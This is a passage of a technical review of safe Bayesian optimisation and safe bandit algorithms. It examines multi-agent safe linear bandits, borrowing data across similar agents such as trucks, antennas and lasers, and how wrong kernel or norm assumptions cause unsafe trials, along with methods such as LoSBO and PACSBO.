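so with α = 0.2 no trial may lose more than a fifth of the usual reward. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, introduced this round-by-round constraint. Earlier "conservative bandits" limited only the running total.

The constraint applies only to the network's average reward, so an individual agent can earn far less than the baseline. If the baseline earns 0.5, a product that earns 0.5 from each of nine influencers and nothing from the tenth averages 0.45 and counts as safe. This may be acceptable for a brand, but it would not be for ten hospitals testing a treatment.

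The search runs in episodes. At the start of each one, a coordinator picks an agent at random, and that agent chooses the action for everyone. The coordinator passes the choice on but collects no rewards. The agent's safe set contains every available x with

xᵀθ̂ − β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≥ (1 − α) r_b,

and it picks the x in this set with the highest upper bound. Since all agents carry out this x, the certified action is the one the team performs.

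If the safe set is empty or the team has explored too little, the agent chooses a slightly perturbed baseline instead:

x = (1 − ρ) x_b + ρζ,

where ζ is a random direction of length 1. For a baseline that stays the same, ρ = α r_b / (S + r_b). The reward of ζ is at least −S, so the reward of the mixture is at least (1 − ρ) r_b − ρS = (1 − α) r_b. This holds whatever the estimates are. The mixture must itself be an available action, however, so the baseline cannot lie at the very edge of the action set.

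The team has explored enough when the smallest eigenvalue of V, which measures how much the team knows about the direction it knows least, reaches (2Lβ / (κ + α r_b))². Here L is the length of the longest action, and κ is a known lower bound on how much better the best action is than the baseline (zero if nothing is known). The confidence interval at the best action is then at most κ + α r_b wide. Since the best action exceeds the safety limit by at least that much, it belongs to every agent's safe set, as in the proof for SGP-UCB. Small steps around the baseline in all directions eventually reveal a linear function everywhere, because it has no dips, unlike the functions that SafeOpt has to handle.

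### Averaging with neighbours

The agent that chooses needs to know about everyone's rewards, so after the first round of an episode, the agents repeat the same action for some rounds while they average their first readings. Suppose three influencers in a row have readings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. In each exchange, the middle one averages all three values, and the outer ones give weight 2/3 to their own value and 1/3 to their neighbour's. The values become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.73, 0.6 and 0.47, so each exchange multiplies the error by 2/3.

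This factor is |λ₂|, the second-largest eigenvalue in size of the matrix of weights (it has nothing to do with the λ in V). It is 0 if everyone can talk to everyone and everyone weights all values equally, and close to 1 in a long chain. Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits*, use a faster method in which each agent also takes its own previous value into account. In episode s, Afsharrad and colleagues run it for

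q(s) = ln(2Ns) / √(2 ln(1/|λ₂|))

exchanges, rounded up, after which each agent's error is at most 1/s. For 100 agents in a row with weights like those above, episode 100 needs about 390 exchanges. Plain averaging would need about 28,000.

### How the averaging error enters the ellipsoid

In episode k, an agent ends up with the reading y_k = x_kᵀθ + n_k + e_k. Here n_k is the average of all the agents' noise and e_k is the averaging error, which is at most 1/k in size. Putting this into the formula for θ̂ gives

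θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹ (Σ_k x_k n_k + Σ_k x_k e_k − λθ).

Each of the three terms contributes one part of the radius:

β_s = (R/√N) √(d ln((1 + sL²/λ)/δ)) + L/√λ + √λ S.

The first part covers the noise. If it is R-sub-Gaussian and independent between agents, the average is R/√N-sub-Gaussian. (The stated assumptions leave out this independence, but a shock that hits all agents at once would not average out.)

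The second part, L/√λ, covers the averaging error. Afsharrad, Oftadeh and colleagues derive it by treating all s errors as at most 1/s, so that s terms of size L/(s√λ) add up to L/√λ. But the errors from early episodes can be as large as 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and with these the same steps give a sum that grows like ln s. We can repair the proof by treating the errors like the noise in Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof, since they enter in the same way. Their contribution is then at most the square root of the sum of their squares, which never exceeds 1.28 because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The published L/√λ is therefore large enough whenever λ is below about 0.6 L².

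Only the noise part of the radius shrinks as the team grows. With the settings of the 2025 experiments (N = 100, R = 0.01, λ = 0.1, L = S = 1), the noise part in episode 100 is about 0.006, the allowance for averaging errors is about 3.16, and the third part is about 0.32. The allowance for averaging errors is therefore nine tenths of the radius, and going from 10 to 100 agents narrows the ellipsoid by less than 1%.

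This width can delay learning considerably. With a fixed baseline, r_b = 0.5, κ = 0.3 and α = 0.2, the smallest eigenvalue of V must reach about 300 before the team may choose anything other than perturbed baseline actions. Each of these actions adds only about 0.002, so the team would need some 136,000 episodes. Making the averaging √N times more accurate takes about a quarter more exchanges in episode 100. Combined with λ = 1/N and the allowance of 1.28/√N, this shrinks the whole radius roughly like 1/√N, and about 620 episodes are enough.

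### What the theorems guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ/2, θ lies in every agent's ellipsoid in every episode. Every action from a safe set then satisfies the constraint, and the perturbed baseline satisfies it even if θ lies outside an ellipsoid. Afsharrad and colleagues give each agent a failure probability of δ/(2N), but they could avoid dividing by N. All agents' estimates contain the same averaged noise and differ only by averaging errors with a fixed limit, so a single probability bound on that noise would cover every agent.

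The certificate uses the baseline's reward at the start of the episode, so it can become invalid if the baseline changes during the episode. With α = 0.2 and an initial baseline reward of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, and an action worth 0.42 passes. If the baseline's reward rises to 0.6 while the agents are still averaging, the limit becomes 0.48 and the team keeps repeating an action that violates it. In a long chain, this could last for hundreds of rounds. Keeping the baseline fixed within each episode avoids the problem.

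Another gap is that the averaging lemma assumes every reading is at most 1 in size, although readings contain unbounded noise. This matters little in a large team, because the proof still works if no reading exceeds √N in size.

The second theorem bounds the cumulative regret relative to the best action. For a fixed baseline, M episodes and n_c uses of the fallback, the regret after T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

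(1 + q(M)) · [2β_M √(2dM ln(1 + ML²/(λd))) + n_c (κ_b + α r_b)],

where κ_b is the gap between the best action and the baseline. The number n_c grows only logarithmically with T, as Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, had shown for one agent. Khezeli and Bitar's earlier bound grew like √T.

Afsharrad and colleagues summarise the regret, up to logarithmic factors, as

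(d/√N) · √T · (1 + ln(NT)/√ln(1/|λ₂|)).

The theorem guarantees less improvement than the factor 1/√N suggests, because the other two parts of β do not shrink with N. Poor connectivity can also cancel the benefit of a larger team. In a chain, 1/√ln(1/|λ₂|) grows in proportion to N, which outweighs a gain of √N.

### The experiments

Afsharrad and colleagues simulated problems with d = 2 over 20,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs. In networks of 100 agents, regret fell as the number of neighbours per agent rose from 4 to 16, 64 and 99. The expected reward stayed above the limit in all four networks, though the averages could hide a rare violation in a single run. A smaller α made the team rely on the baseline for longer and increased its regret.

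The last experiment varied the size of the team and measured the error in the estimate of θ after 1,000 rounds:

| Agents | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.00326 | 0.00106 | 0.00055 | 0.00052 |
| Error if it fell like 1/√N | 0.00326 | 0.00103 | 0.00033 | 0.00010 |

Ten agents do about as well as the 1/√N rule predicts, but going from 100 to 1,000 agents brings almost no further improvement. This is probably because the term λθ pulls every estimate towards zero by an amount that does not depend on N. In this experiment and the one that varied α, every agent could communicate with every other, so one exchange gave the exact average and neither experiment tested the allowance for averaging errors.

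### What fails for a general kernel

The averaging step does not need a linear reward. Each agent exchanges one number at a time and knows every action, so it could put the averaged readings into a GP with any kernel. If every agent's own reward function has norm at most B, combining the error estimate above with Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof gives the multiplier

b_s = B + [R √(2(γ_s + 1 + ln(1/δ))/N) + 1.28] / √λ.

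This result is derived from their proof and is not a published theorem. With it, the agents could use SafeOpt's rule to certify common actions. In a platoon, the common action would be the full list of gains, so every truck would have to know the whole list, which Tokmak and colleagues rule out.

The exploration test fails first, because the squared-exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many parameters and any finite number of trials leaves some directions untested. Amani and colleagues face this problem in their single-agent algorithm and replace the kernel with a finite list of features for the analysis. The fallback also fails, because the reward of a mixture of actions no longer equals the same mixture of their rewards. Even a small step from the baseline therefore needs a limit on the reward function's slope or norm to be safe. Such steps also reveal little about distant actions,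 so the team would have to expand its safe set gradually, as SafeOpt does.

A further difficulty arises when agents choose different actions. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Linear Bandits with Safety Constraints* (Amani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) solves the linear case for agents that share an unknown reward and an unknown safety limit. The agents pass their actions and readings through the network, and after enough exchanges each agent adds them to its own V and to a vector of d numbers, after which it can discard the data. All actions are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and regret grows at nearly the same rate as with a central computer.

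With the squared-exponential kernel, V and the vector would have infinitely many entries, so the agents would have to store and forward all the raw data or agree on an approximation. The exchange also relies on linearity because it delivers each action and its reading multiplied by the same factor close to 1. The scaled pair is still a valid data point for a linear reward, but for a nonlinear reward the agent must divide out the factor first.

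Several methods reduce how much the agents send. *Communication Efficient Distributed Learning for Kernelized Contextual Bandits* (2022) summarises the data with a small set of representative points and needs communication of order N²γ³, where γ is the information gain from all NT readings. Pavlovic, Salgia and Zhao (2024), in *Order-Optimal Regret in Distributed Kernel Bandits using Uniform Sampling with Shared Randomness*, achieve the best possible order of regret with communication that grows more slowly than both N and T, but they need a central server. Rai and Mou (2023), in *Distributed Optimization via Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, study the setting closest to the network described here. Each agent has its own unknown function, and the agents maximise the average of these functions, sharing only their estimates of that average with their neighbours. The regret bound grows like N²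 in a general network. In *Robust, Online, and Adaptive Decentralized Gaussian Processes* (2025), neighbours average summaries of their data until their predictions approach those of a central GP.

These methods bound regret or approximate a central prediction, and none of them certifies that each trial is safe. A certificate would have to include the approximation error in its multiplier, which can take a lot of computation. In the analysis of Amani and colleagues, an error in the kernel can change the variance by up to 4t³/σ² times that error, a factor of 400 billion after 1,000 rounds with σ = 0.1. Keeping the change in variance below 0.004 would require a kernel accurate to 10⁻¹⁴. For four inputs, their worst-case formula then gives about two million features, up to a constant factor, and the matrix that replaces V would have four trillion entries.

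## Borrowing data from similar agents

A truck that joins a fleet can learn from trucks that have already finished tuning. It chooses only its own gain, so the constraint is the same as for a single truck and there is no joint action to certify. But the trucks differ in mass and tyres, so their readings come from different functions, and the model needs an assumption about how much can be inferred about one truck's score from another's. SafeMaC's drones can pool their readings in one GP because they all measure the same hazard.

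### One Gaussian process for several agents

A multi-task GP treats the agent's identity as an extra input. The usual version multiplies two kernels:

k((x, i), (x', j)) = C_ij · k(x, x').

As before, k(x, x') compares gains, while C_ij compares agents i and j. If C_ii = 1 for every agent, C_ij is the assumed correlation c between two agents' scores at the same gain. Each agent has a separate GP when c = 0, and all readings are treated as readings of one function when c = 1. The formulas for the mean and variance stay the same, but the table of kernel values now covers every agent's readings.

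In the first worked example, a truck had one reading of 1 at gain 4, and gain 4.8 failed the test. Suppose another truck has driven once with gain 4.8 and also read 1. The first truck's prediction for gain 4.8 then depends on c:

| Assumed correlation | Mean and standard deviation | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77, 0.58 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.89, 0.56 | −0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.94, 0.42 | 0.10 |

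With c = 0.9, the truck can go straight to gain 4.8 and skip the trial at 4.4.

If the agents or conditions differ in something measurable, such as load, a kernel can compare its values directly. This makes the model a contextual GP. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) combines such a kernel with GoOSE to retune a controller when its task changes. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024) returns to the safe seed if the GP can't certify any setting for the new task. This fallback is safe only if the seed is safe for every task that can come up.

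Borrowed data can also open regions that the agent could not reach on its own. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove that an ordinary GP cannot certify points as safe beyond a certain distance from its data. In their example, that distance is 0.56 with ten readings, and the next safe region is more than 0.7 away. The distance grows with the number of readings and, by the same formula, would reach 0.7 at about 80, so the theorem does not rule out the second region for a long search. When Li and colleagues add data from a similar function, the GP becomes confident enough to certify the second region. This works because the two functions rise above the threshold in nearly the same places.

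### When the assumed correlation is too high

Suppose truck 1 has driven ten times with gain 8 and averaged a score of 1. Averaging cuts the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.01. Truck 2 has readings only near gain 4, too far away to matter. Its prediction for gain 8 has mean c/1.01 and variance 1 − c²/1.01:

| Correlation | Mean and standard deviation | Lower estimate | Chance that gain 8 is unsafe |
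|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.87 | −1.24 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.79, 0.61 | −0.42 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.94, 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.2% |

Gain 8 passes if the assumed correlation is above 0.90. If the assumed correlation is 0.95 but the true correlation is 0.5, truck 2 will drive with a gain that has a 28% chance of being unsafe. A true score of −0.3, for example, would be less than one standard deviation below the correct mean, but 3.8 standard deviations below the model's mean. More runs by truck 1 would not help, because they would not measure how the two trucks differ.

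If f_1 and f_2 are fixed functions, the same mistake shows up in the norm. Under the multi-task kernel, the squared norm of the pair is

‖f_1 + f_2‖² / (2(1 + c)) + ‖f_1 − f_2‖² / (2(1 − c)).

When c is high, differences between the trucks therefore add more to the norm. Scores of 1 and −0.3 at the same gain require a norm of at least 1.36 if c = 0.5, and at least 4.13 if c = 0.95. With a norm bound of B = 2, assuming c = 0.95 rules out the true functions.

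An engineer may find it easier to bound the difference between the two trucks' scores directly. If they never differ by more than Δ, gain x is safe for truck 2 whenever truck 1's lower bound at x is at least h + Δ. This doesn't rely on a correlation between the trucks, but Δ has to hold for gains that truck 2 has never tried.

Most methods estimate the correlation from data, and this takes more data than a new agent usually has. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, give a lower limit for the variance of the estimate when two agents have both tried the same N settings:

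(1 − c²)² / (N(1 + c²)).

For N = 10, the standard error of the estimated correlation is at least 0.21 if the true correlation is 0.5, and at least 0.09 if it is 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is about enough to certify a gain of 8, but it is little more than one standard error above a true value of 0.8.

Closely spaced settings add less information. Hvarfner and colleagues limit the effective number of pairs to (w/ℓ)^d, where w is the width of the range, ℓ is the kernel's length-scale and d is the number of inputs. For one gain with a range of 10 and a length-scale of 2, the limit is five pairs, however many runs the trucks make. This limit is best treated as a rule of thumb for noisy readings, since without noise every shared setting would count as a full pair.

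In one simulation, two source functions each had a true correlation of 0.8 with the target. From five target readings and four from each source, the standard method estimated correlations of +1.00 and −0.95. Sign errors like this were common over 25 repetitions. For a truck, a wrong sign could make a gain look safe because another truck had crashed with it.

Hvarfner and colleagues recommend estimating each agent's mean and scale together with the correlation, ruling out negative correlations, and testing some of the same settings on both agents. They study optimisation without safety constraints, but their advice helps less when every trial has to be safe. Ruling out negative correlations prevents the estimate of −0.95 but not the one of +1.00. The trucks can share only test settings that truck 2 has already certified, which lie near its seed. The two trucks may behave alike at low gains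 and differently at high ones, but the multi-task kernel uses the same correlation for the whole range.

### Antennas that learn from other networks

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by Alina Castell Blasco and Maxime Bouton of Ericsson Research, uses borrowed data to tune mobile networks. An antenna's tilt and beam width affect how many users it reaches and how much interference they experience. Trying one setting in a live network can take a day. When the algorithm, CoSBO, tunes the tilt, the objective is the average user's data rate, and the safety constraint is a minimum number of users with an acceptable signal.

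A new antenna has no tilt data to compare with that of other antennas, so CoSBO uses beam width to find a similar one. It assumes that every antenna already has a model of how beam width affects performance. It computes the Pearson correlation between the new antenna's model and each of the others, and chooses the antenna with the highest correlation as the collaborator. CoSBO then takes ten points from the collaborator's tilt model and adds them to the new antenna's GPs for both performance and safety.

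Each point also has a context value, which is the Pearson correlation for borrowed points and 1 for the antenna's own readings. The kernel compares these values, so borrowed points have less influence than the antenna's own. CoSBO then runs SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints.

Castell Blasco and Bouton tested CoSBO on 15 simulated networks, made from five city maps with three traffic loads each. They used ten safe starting points per network and 60 rounds per search. For tilt, CoSBO reached the best value about seven rounds earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which could save a week in a live network. For beam width, the two methods' results overlapped considerably, though CoSBO was slightly ahead on average early on.

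They then repeated the test with the least similar collaborators, whose correlations averaged 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beam width. CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC, so poor collaborators neither helped nor slowed the search. The gain from good collaborators may be smaller in practice. Each map appears with three traffic loads, so the best collaborator may have been the same map with a different load, and a real operator may not have such a close match.

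The experiments do not show whether CoSBO was safe. Each method made 9,000 trials per parameter, and the simulator could have checked coverage in every one, but the reported results include only the best objective value found so far, with no count of violations. The description does not exclude unsafe trials from this measure, so a tilt with a high data rate and too little coverage could have contributed to the seven-round lead.

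### Whether SafeOpt-MC's guarantee carries over

Castell Blasco and Bouton write that their method, CoSBO, keeps SafeOpt-MC's formal guarantees. The proof of those guarantees in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* requires valid confidence intervals. CoSBO's intervals also depend on points borrowed from other antennas, so they are valid only if the antennas are as similar as the kernel assumes.

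In the paper's beam-width tuning example, the borrowed points create three separate safe regions, and CoSBO explores all of them. The antenna starts with only one reading of its own, which can support at most one region. In the other two, the first trial is safe only if the collaborator's coverage predicts the antenna's well.

CoSBO calculates the correlation between agents from their performance functions, then uses it for the safety function as well, with little evidence that it applies there. To tune tilt, it must also assume that antennas with similar responses to beam width respond similarly to tilt. Castell Blasco and Bouton support this assumption by noting that the search was faster with good collaborators than with poor ones, but that is evidence about performance, not coverage.

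The Pearson correlation also does not measure differences in level. If one antenna's coverage is 0.3 lower than another's at every setting, their correlation is still 1. The experiments avoid this problem by scaling each network's results to run from 0 to 1, using the true minimum and maximum from the simulator. An operator would have to estimate these, and any error would shift the borrowed points. The scaling also changes what counts as safe, because the threshold of 0.4 means 40% of the way from a network's worst coverage to its best, which can be a different number of users in each network.

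Picking the highest estimated correlation also favours overestimates. Suppose all 14 other networks have a true correlation of 0.5 with the new one, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.21. The highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average.

The context value may also discount borrowed points too little. The paper lists a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1 and gives no separate value for the context. If the same length-scale applies to the context, a Pearson correlation p becomes a correlation of exp(−(1 − p)²/2) in the GP. The table below combines this with the paper's other settings (a kernel variance of 0.5 and β = 2, which gives a multiplier of 1.41) and a prior mean of zero. The last column gives the coverage a single borrowed point needs to certify the same setting for the new antenna.

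| Pearson correlation | Correlation in the GP | Borrowed coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.39 | 0.83 | more than 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | more than 1 |

Scaled coverage cannot exceed 1, so under these assumptions, data from the poor collaborators in the experiments could not have certified any setting as safe on its own. Moderately similar collaborators are more dangerous. With a Pearson correlation of 0.64, a borrowed coverage of 0.8 is enough to certify a setting. But if 0.64 is also the real correlation between the coverage functions, that setting has a 42% chance of being unsafe under the GP formulas.

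Castell Blasco and Bouton leave a minimum correlation for collaborators to future work. A simpler way to keep the guarantee is to use borrowed points only in the model of the objective, and the antenna's own readings for safety. A misleading collaborator could then waste trials but not make them unsafe. The cost is that the antenna can no longer jump to separate safe regions. (The paper's printed formula for the safe set also tests the wrong point. Taken literally, one safe setting would certify the entire range.)

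### Bounds that allow for an unknown correlation

Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, widen the confidence intervals to account for uncertainty about the correlations between tasks. Their main task is a real system and the other tasks are simulations of it, so an unsafe setting in a simulation does no damage. They put a prior distribution on Σ, the matrix of these correlations, and update it with the data. From this they find a set of matrices that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ₁.

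Their theorem assumes that the functions are random draws from a multi-task GP. It also assumes a multiplier b(Σ) whose intervals would hold with probability at least 1 − δ₂ if Σ were known. The GP then works with one matrix Σ' from the range and uses the larger multiplier

γ · max b(Σ) + 2λ‖y‖/σ,

where the maximum is over the range, ‖y‖ is the root of the summed squares of all readings, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With this multiplier, the intervals hold at all points with probability at least (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂), or about 90% if both are 0.05. The factor γ allows for error in the variance and λ for error in the mean.

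For two trucks, if the GP works with correlation c', then γ² is the largest value that (1 + c)/(1 + c') or (1 − c)/(1 − c') takes for any c in the range. Suppose the data only narrow c to between 0.5 and 0.95. Working with 0.95 gives γ = 3.16, and working with 0.5 gives γ = 1.14. With b = 2 and λ ignored for now, the lower estimate for gain 8 is −1.12 in the first case and −1.48 in the second, so the unsafe gain fails in both. If the data had narrowed c to between 0.92 and 0.98, gain 8 would pass with a lower estimate of 0.09. This part of the bound works as it should, because the truck can use the borrowed data only once the range for the correlation is narrow.

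The part with λ is far more restrictive. With the range from 0.5 to 0.95 and a working correlation of 0.5, λ is 3.16 and adds 63 to the multiplier. More data do not solve this, because the interval always contains zero. The identity in Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof implies that the weights in the posterior mean have a Euclidean norm of at most σ_t(x)/σ, so the mean is at most σ_t(x)‖y‖/σ in absolute value. Since λ is always at least 1, the interval extends at least twice that far on each side of the mean. In the truck example, where both the prior mean and the threshold are zero, the full bound could therefore never certify any gain. It can certify something only if the threshold is below the prior mean.

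Lübsen and colleagues set λ to zero in their experiments to avoid overly cautious bounds when only the main task has to be safe. They also set b = 2 and adjusted the remaining constants so that a search without simulations was safe. Their theorem does not cover these choices. It also applies to only one data set at a time, so a guarantee for a whole search would require dividing δ₁ and δ₂ among the rounds.

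The experiments simulate the system that synchronises lasers at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg. The algorithm tunes the controllers for a chain of lasers and must keep the synchronisation error below 30. In each round it evaluates the main task once and two deliberately inaccurate simulations 15 times. With two lasers, it found the optimum at every level of inaccuracy tested, but the search took longer when the simulations were less accurate. With five lasers and model errors of up to 10%, it found better settings than either a line search or a method similar to SafeOpt, and it used fewer evaluations of the main task. Lübsen and colleagues report how quickly the searches improved but do not count violations of the error limit.

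The theorem takes b(Σ) as given. For a finite set of candidates, the Bayesian formula of Srinivas and colleagues provides it, since that formula does not depend on the kernel. For continuous ranges, Lübsen and Eichler (2025) derive multipliers for several tasks in *An Analysis of Safety Guarantees in Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, covering both randomly drawn functions and fixed ones.

The range of correlations also depends on the prior. Lübsen and colleagues use a prior with a parameter that can favour either high or low correlations. With only a few readings, the posterior stays close to the prior, so if the prior favours high correlations, the algorithm can certify settings as safe with almost no evidence about them.

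## What happens when the assumed constants are wrong

The user has to choose several inputs before the first trial: the kernel and its length-scale, the norm bound B or the Lipschitz constant L, a bound on the noise, and the seed set. A finite number of trials can show that such a choice is wrong, but not that it is right. For example, given a truck's exact scores at ten gains, we can calculate the smallest norm that a function through those scores can have. The true norm is at least that large, but it may be much larger, because the score could dip between two of the gains. Similarly, the steepest slope between tried gains gives only a lower bound on L. A seed can also be wrong, for example if gain 4 was safe on an empty truck and the truck is now loaded.

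### A certified gain that is unsafe

Suppose the truck has driven with gain 4 and scored 1, the threshold is 0, and the readings contain no noise, so the multiplier is B. With the kernel from the first worked example, the prediction for gain 4.8 has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.52. If the engineer assumes B = 1, the lower bound is 0.33, so gain 4.8 passes.

The assumption B = 1 fits the data, because a function that scores 1 at gain 4 can have a norm as low as 1. But if the true score at gain 4.8 is −0.1, the function's norm must be at least 2.08. The first reading that contradicts B = 1 then comes from the unsafe run at gain 4.8. With B = 2.1, the lower bound there would have been −0.25, and the truck would not have tried that gain.

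A wrong length-scale can do the same damage even when B is right. If the engineer uses B = 2.1 but sets the bandwidth w to 4 instead of 2, the lower bound at gain 4.8 rises to 0.38 and the unsafe gain passes again. If the true function is a sum of two bumps with w = 2, no value of B is correct for the wider kernel, because the function does not belong to that kernel's RKHS. Fiedler and colleagues warn that this can happen even if the engineer has picked the right type of kernel.

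An L that is too low has a similar effect. In the ten-gain example, L was 0.5 and gain 6 scored 0.25. With L = 0.2, an exact reading at gain 6 would certify gain 7 as safe, although it scores −0.10. The scores at gains 1 and 2 differ by 0.4, more than an L of 0.2 allows, so the truck could have detected the mistake by comparing them, but only if it did so before it reached gain 7.

### Multipliers set by hand

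Most applications fix the multiplier at 2 or 3, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no implementation before theirs that used a theoretically valid value. The multiplier cannot be tuned by trial and error when every trial has to be safe, because an unsafe trial would be the sign that it was too low.

One experiment used 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function left its confidence interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets on average. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so some functions almost never left the interval and others left it most of the time. Failures are expected because, far from the data, the interval runs from −2 to 2, while a function with norm 10 can reach values of up to 10.

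A confidence interval can fail to contain the true function value without causing an unsafe trial, so SafeOpt itself was also run 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The algorithm always had a valid Lipschitz constant L, and the allowed failure probability δ was 0.01 wherever the norm bound B determined the confidence multiplier. Final performance measures how far the function value at the recommended point has risen from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum.

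| Setting | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The averages look much better than the worst cases, but the guarantee has to hold for each function separately. With B = 2.5, only 0.9% of all runs were unsafe, which is below δ = 0.01, but 13% of runs were unsafe for the worst function.

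Setting B very high is not a practical fix. In the last row, where B is twice its true value, two thirds of the runs never started. A cautious value is also hard to identify, because Fiedler and colleagues found no formula for calculating the norm from engineering knowledge.

Another experiment used the correct B but a length-scale four times too long. The paper reports unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of runs for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1%. Replacing the true Matérn kernel with a squared-exponential one of the same length-scale barely changed the results.

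Violations also occur on real hardware. In Wang and colleagues' motor experiment, their algorithm broke a threshold 39 times in five searches of 100 trials each. Most of these violations were of softer limits on performance or steady-state error, and the researchers saw no damage from excessive current. But the algorithm certifies soft and hard limits by the same rule, so the violations suggest that its confidence intervals were too narrow, although noise can also push the reading at a safe setting below the threshold. Wang and colleagues recommend adding physical interlocks, emergency shutdown or a model-based safety filter on safety-critical machines.

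### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B. Their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) needs a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise never exceeds in size. After a trial at x_t with reading y_t, it adds every x to the safe set for which

y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h.

The true score at x_t is at least y_t − E, and it falls by at most L · d(x_t, x) between x_t and x. If L, E and the seeds are correct, every trial is therefore safe with certainty, with no failure probability δ. The GP only helps choose the next trial, so the user can tune its kernel and multiplier freely, even during the search. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that L can come from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation.

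On the same 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than SafeOpt with the correct B. This safety was guaranteed in advance, because the researchers set L to the true function's steepest slope plus 10% and kept the noise within a known limit. The experiment therefore measures performance but does not test what happens when an engineer guesses L. There is also no proof that LoSBO reaches the best certifiable point. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can fail to explore in unusual cases, although they have not seen this happen.

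Choosing E involves a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and certifying new gains. A safe gain just above the threshold can produce a reading below it, which might trigger an emergency stop. To avoid this, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the noise limit. In the ten-gain example, suppose the noise never exceeds 0.2. Gain 5 scores 0.65, so its readings can't exceed 0.85. With E = 0.2, a reading of 0.7 at gain 5 is enough to certify gain 6. Raising E to 0.4 increases the required reading to 0.9, so gain 6 can't be certified this way.

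Gaussian noise is unbounded, but a large E still gives a useful guarantee. Only noise above +E can produce a false certificate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that it exceeds +E at least once in 100 trials is about 13% for E = 0.3 and about 3 in 100,000 for E = 0.5.

### Estimating B from the data

Other researchers keep B and try to estimate it during the search. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates random functions that fit the readings and calculates the norm of each. B must be at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. For a test function with norm 1, the required B fell from 5.71 after 5 readings to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

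The theorem states that B is then large enough with probability at least 1 − δ if the random functions have, on average, at least the norm of the true function. Whether they do depends on how many kernel bumps the user gives each random function and how large the user lets the weights be. With 100 bumps and weights of at most 1, the norms go up to about 10. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the condition can fail if the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the weight limit is low. The user still has to guess how rough the function might be, although the readings then refine the guess. The paper does not prove that the whole search is safe.

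Its successor, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, provides such a proof under a different assumption. In each round, Tokmak and colleagues simulate 1,000 functions and set B to roughly the 80th largest of their norms. (A neural network's estimate can raise B further but isn't used in the proof.) They assume that the true norm is another draw from the same distribution as the simulated norms, so it has about an 8% chance of exceeding the 80th largest. The theorem allows a failure probability of γ = 0.1 for this step, with confidence 1 − κ = 99% that the simulated functions are not an unlucky sample. All trials are then safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), or 89% at δ = 0.01.

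Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is essentially Bayesian. The true function is fixed, and nobody can sample from the process that produced it. The method underestimated the norm for only two of 200 test functions. But these were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the simulated ones, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of function. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and missed the optimum with B = 25, while the new method stayed safe and found it. The method also tuned a real pendulum for 30 rounds without a violation.

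Part of the algorithm's advantage comes from estimating a separate norm bound B for small cubes around each tried setting, in addition to the global one. This helps because norms tend to be largest where the system becomes unstable, and the algorithm never samples there. With three cubes per setting, 30 rounds produce about 90 cubes. The theorem covers each cube individually, so a guarantee for the whole search requires dividing the allowed failure probabilities among them.

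### Simulating the noise or the function

The noise limit R can be as wrong as B. The scenario method for general noise, described earlier, replaces R with a noise simulator but still needs the kernel and the exact norm. In one test by Tokmak and colleagues, with heavy-tailed noise that grows with the parameter, the standard method made unsafe trials and the scenario method did not. However, they gave the standard method R = 0.00001, although the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in the middle of the range. The test therefore shows the effect of an R about 10,000 times too small, and the heavy tails may have contributed little.

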